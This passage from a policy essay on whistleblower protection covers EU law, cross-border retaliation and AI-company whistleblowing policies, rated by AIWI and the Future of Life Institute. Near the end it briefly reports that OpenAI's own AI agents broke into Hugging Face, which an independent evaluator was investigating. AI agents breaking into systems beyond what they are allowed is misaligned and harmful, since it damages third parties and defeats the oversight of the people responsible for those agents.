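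WIN followed this through the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a website that tracks each country's law. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, date the Monitor to 2020. The coalition's news page, *Half a decade of whistleblower directive advocacy* (WhistleblowerProtection.EU, 2021), lists an "EU Whistleblowing Meter" from June 2020 and the Monitor from June 2021, so the Meter was probably an early version of the Monitor.

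The new laws are better at prohibiting retaliation than at remedying it. In April 2026, *Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026), which Myers co-wrote, rated all 27 states against 20 standards. The average score was 14.2, and no country scored above 18. Most states did well on who the law protects and on banning gagging clauses, but badly on full compensation and interim relief, two of the six tests from 2016. The weakest area was protection for people such as auditors, who report wrongdoing as part of their job.

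Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely impose them. Many laws also repeat the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden actually shifts to the employer. The Directive contributes to this problem by letting employers rely on "duly justified grounds", which could allow them to find another reason to dismiss a whistleblower.

Devine and colleagues also worry that a corrupt organisation could use its internal channel, a feature WIN had put first among the Directive's strengths in 2019, to learn what evidence exists against it, cover up the wrongdoing and discredit the whistleblower. The right to report directly to an authority is the main safeguard against this. In 2023 Transparency International found that 19 of the 20 countries it reviewed fell short on at least one of four basic points, one of which was that right.

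The Commission must fully evaluate the Directive and expected to report by the end of 2026. The evaluation does not seem to have appeared by late November, when Just Access was still asking in *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026) whether the law needed revision. Nowers and Terracol would rather not change the text. They expect business groups to ask for a higher threshold for internal channels, 250 employees instead of 50, and they want the Commission to issue guidance and act against states that break the rules. Their choice is cautious, because only new legislation could fully close several of the gaps they list, such as the restriction to EU law. Under that restriction, the food technician might have no protection if she had found fraud with a town council's money.

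### When retaliation crosses a border

The number of whistleblower laws has grown quickly outside the EU as well. In 2025 Myers counted 62 dedicated laws worldwide, up from 12 in 2010, although her regional figures add up to 64. All but six cover more than the public sector. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, around 150 countries with some legal protection, presumably because it includes provisions in other laws.

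Most of these laws are of little use when the retaliation happens in another country. Myers's main example is Jonathan Taylor, a British oil industry whistleblower who had worked for a company based in Monaco. He gave authorities in four countries evidence that the company had covered up bribery in Brazil. His former employer pursued him for defamation in the Netherlands, where he had never worked and was not a citizen. In 2020 Croatia arrested him on an alert that stemmed from the company's criminal complaint in Monaco, and he spent 11 months fighting the case in Croatian courts before he could leave.

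PIDA can cover disclosures about wrongdoing abroad, but the worker needs a sufficient connection to UK employment law, which a job in Monaco may not provide. The deadline for putting the Directive into national law had not passed when Croatia arrested Taylor, so his case doesn't show that the Directive failed. It might have helped him against the defamation claim, but it has no specific rules on cross-border retaliation and does not bind Monaco. Myers thinks the EU's 2024 directive against SLAPPs may help in some cross-border cases. It applies to civil claims, though, so it would not have stopped an arrest on a criminal complaint.

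WIN wrote to Croatia's justice minister in May 2021 to oppose Taylor's extradition. A month later, Myers criticised the UK government for not standing up for Taylor, who had cooperated with its Serious Fraud Office.

### More than one messenger

SLAPPs threaten journalists as well as whistleblowers, and Myers argues that the two groups now depend on each other. In the interview by Coughtrie and Myers, she said journalists had become easier to attack as traditional media organisations declined and more journalists worked alone. If a lawsuit stops a story, whistleblowers lose a way to reach the public. Journalists may also be a whistleblower's only protection, because they decide how to tell the story and when to publish it. Myers said many of the enquiries WIN receives come from young freelancers who realise late that they may have put a source at risk. She wants them to contact a whistleblower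 organisation well before publication, and to treat whistleblowers as experts who can help them understand the material.

More broadly, Myers advises against letting a case depend on one person. Employers find it easier to discredit a single whistleblower than a whole community that agrees with that person. WIN therefore tries to help civil society take up the message quickly, so that the whistleblower is "not the only messenger".

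Myers gives the example of an investigation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa and the campaign group Global Witness, with help from two local bank employees. The organisations, the bankers and several journalists faced legal action in more than one country. When the two bankers came forward publicly, they discovered that a Congolese court had sentenced them to death in their absence. The involvement of organisations and journalists had not removed the danger, but it allowed WIN and its members to campaign for the bankers alongside organisations that already knew the evidence.

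## Work with technology and AI workers

Myers wants journalists to treat whistleblowers as experts. In the technology industry, WIN has helped whistleblowers write their own accounts, because it argues that much of what they go through is lost when someone else tells the story. It created Whistleblowers' Corner, part of the stories guide in the Tech Worker Handbook, a free online resource for people in the industry who are thinking of speaking out. The contributors hope to help others in the same position and to show organisations how they could support whistleblowers better.

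Everyone in the Corner has gone public or is prepared to, which makes them unusual, since PCaW's callers almost never went to the media first. People who raised a concern quietly and kept their jobs are unlikely to appear there, as are people whose contracts still forbid them to talk.

Such contracts have been a particular problem at AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that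 confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit formerly called OAISIS, supports people in this position. It puts them in touch with lawyers, offers grants for their legal defence, and runs a service that lets them consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a WIN Member, hosts AIWI, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

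On 30 July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign in Washington asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. WIN and some of its member organisations also joined. In WIN's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), Myers said that the industry's lack of transparency should concern everyone who wants to develop the technology well. She added that companies need "clear and effective whistleblowing policies" to deal with risks early and safely, and that they need to tell the public about them.

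Myers did not say how dangerous she thinks AI is. Her argument would apply equally to a bank or a hospital, and it fits her earlier call for organisations to be accountable for how they run their whistleblowing systems.

### Three levels of openness

AIWI rates companies on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems. At level 0, a company says that it has a policy, perhaps with a hotline number and a general promise not to retaliate. At level 1, it publishes the policy itself, so outsiders can see who may report, what they may report, who investigates and what protection whistleblowers get. At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left. Level 2 seems achievable, as AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their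 cases.

At the campaign's launch, OpenAI passed level 0 because it acknowledged having a policy, and level 1 because it had published that policy in October 2024, after the row over its non-disparagement agreements. It failed level 2 because it published nothing about outcomes. The other five companies that AIWI rated (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) got no further than level 0.

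The pass at level 1 was generous. AIWI's description of that level lists feedback timelines and enforceable rights, though only as examples of what a company might publish. When AIWI later evaluated OpenAI's three-page policy, it found no commitment to give whistleblowers feedback and thought that standard American employment terms probably overrode the promised protections. Wim Vandekerckhove, Myers's co-author from 2016, was one of the experts who contributed to and reviewed that evaluation.

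OpenAI replaced the policy in January 2026 with a 13-page version. The company now commits to acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30, and has a separate review process for AI safety concerns. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's feedback arrived, so it is hard to know how much the campaign contributed. The new policy still has no appeals process and does not cover publishing results, so OpenAI remains at level 1.

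In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a private whistleblowing policy but expected to share more soon, according to its survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It published a policy the following month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said that unpublished policies covered other misconduct. In June 2026, AIWI's rating table still gave Anthropic a "No" for level 1. The table was probably out of date, because AIWI had itself announced the publication as a step to level 1.

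The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also scores the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies, using 29 criteria. The table gives its results for AIWI's six companies, taken from its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
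| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, though its code of conduct refers to one | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 |

The institute found no public policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud either. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and to internal and external reviews, so it may be the closest to level 2, but only if it publishes what it finds.

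### What a published policy is worth

AIWI says that publishing a policy does not guarantee strong protection. The scores are consistent with this, since Google DeepMind has no public policy but scores slightly higher than OpenAI. However, much of Google's score is based on its answers to the institute's questionnaire, which outsiders cannot check against the policy. The low scores for xAI and Mistral are also hard to interpret, because the institute gives zero wherever it has no information. Both problems would be smaller if the companies published their policies.

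Workers may benefit more than outside raters do from public whistleblowing policies, because they can read them without anyone noticing. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One insider wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the system. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the internal process. AIWI gives quotations but no figures on this point, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

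The details of a policy can matter too. Meta scored full marks for confidentiality and for listing prohibited forms of retaliation, but zero on whether its policy states that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. Meta is enforcing such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting *Careless People*, her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

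Even a well-written policy may fail when the company and the employee disagree about what happened. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation broadly to include isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) also distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except where the law protects the disclosure.

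In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers replied that they did not believe their dealings with outside parties had gone beyond what their jobs required. One of them had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch and two co-authors (2026) treat the dismissals as evidence against voluntary self-policing. Koch founded AIWI and is hardly neutral, and the facts are in dispute. But even though OpenAI published the policy, it also wrote it, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty.

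Few companies have answered the campaign directly. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when the AI publication Transformer asked whether they would publish, according to its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Another company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

The industry has objected mainly to whistleblower laws. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly support California's law, SB 53. The trade-secret objection has some force against protecting disclosures, which may contain technical secrets, but very little against publishing a policy, which only describes a procedure.

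AIWI also advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they use an internal channel for anything serious, even though it is trying to improve those channels. It cites figures from the US financial regulator, the SEC, showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. This is partly because most people start internally, and an employer cannot punish a report it doesn't know about. But the advice is still sound, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that people who report only internally, and not to the SEC, get no protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, one of the main financial whistleblower laws.

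### What the law adds

Priya, an imaginary safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco, believes its new model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and that ten patients might die. Her managers disagree. No law forbids the company from releasing the model.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects employees like Priya who report a danger to the authorities, but only if it arises from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so ten patients would not meet it. The law would also protect her if she reported that the company had violated SB 53 itself. It requires an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not commit the company to monthly updates, though it may provide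 them in practice.

In Paris, Priya could use a secure tool that the EU launched in November 2025 to report suspected breaches of its AI Act. The EU Whistleblowing Directive has protected people against retaliation for reporting such breaches only since 2 August 2026, so for about eight months people could use the tool without that protection. To be protected now, Priya would still need reasonable grounds to think the company had broken EU law.

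She might be better off in London, at least on this point. PIDA covers a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Her difficulty would be finding the right regulator, since the UK has no specific prescribed person for technology.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bring American law closer to this. It would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or public health and safety, even if their company had broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Their version also covers contractors. Congress had adopted neither proposal by late August 2026.

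Even a law like that could leave Priya exposed in ways that Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, try to address. Finding dangers is her job, so the company might argue that she was only doing her work and had not blown the whistle. Auditors have a similar problem under many of Europe's new laws. If she is not a US citizen and is dismissed, she could lose the visa she needs to stay and fight the case. She would probably also lose equity. Median self-reported pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Ganz and Koch want the law to explicitly include equity in compensation and to let a whistleblower with a credible case stay in the country temporarily.

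Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the press in the United States because such a rule has no precedent there, although international best practice allows these disclosures when the danger is urgent or the wrongdoing persists. Their model law would not protect Priya if she went to a newspaper in San Francisco after the authorities ignored her, though PIDA might protect her in London.
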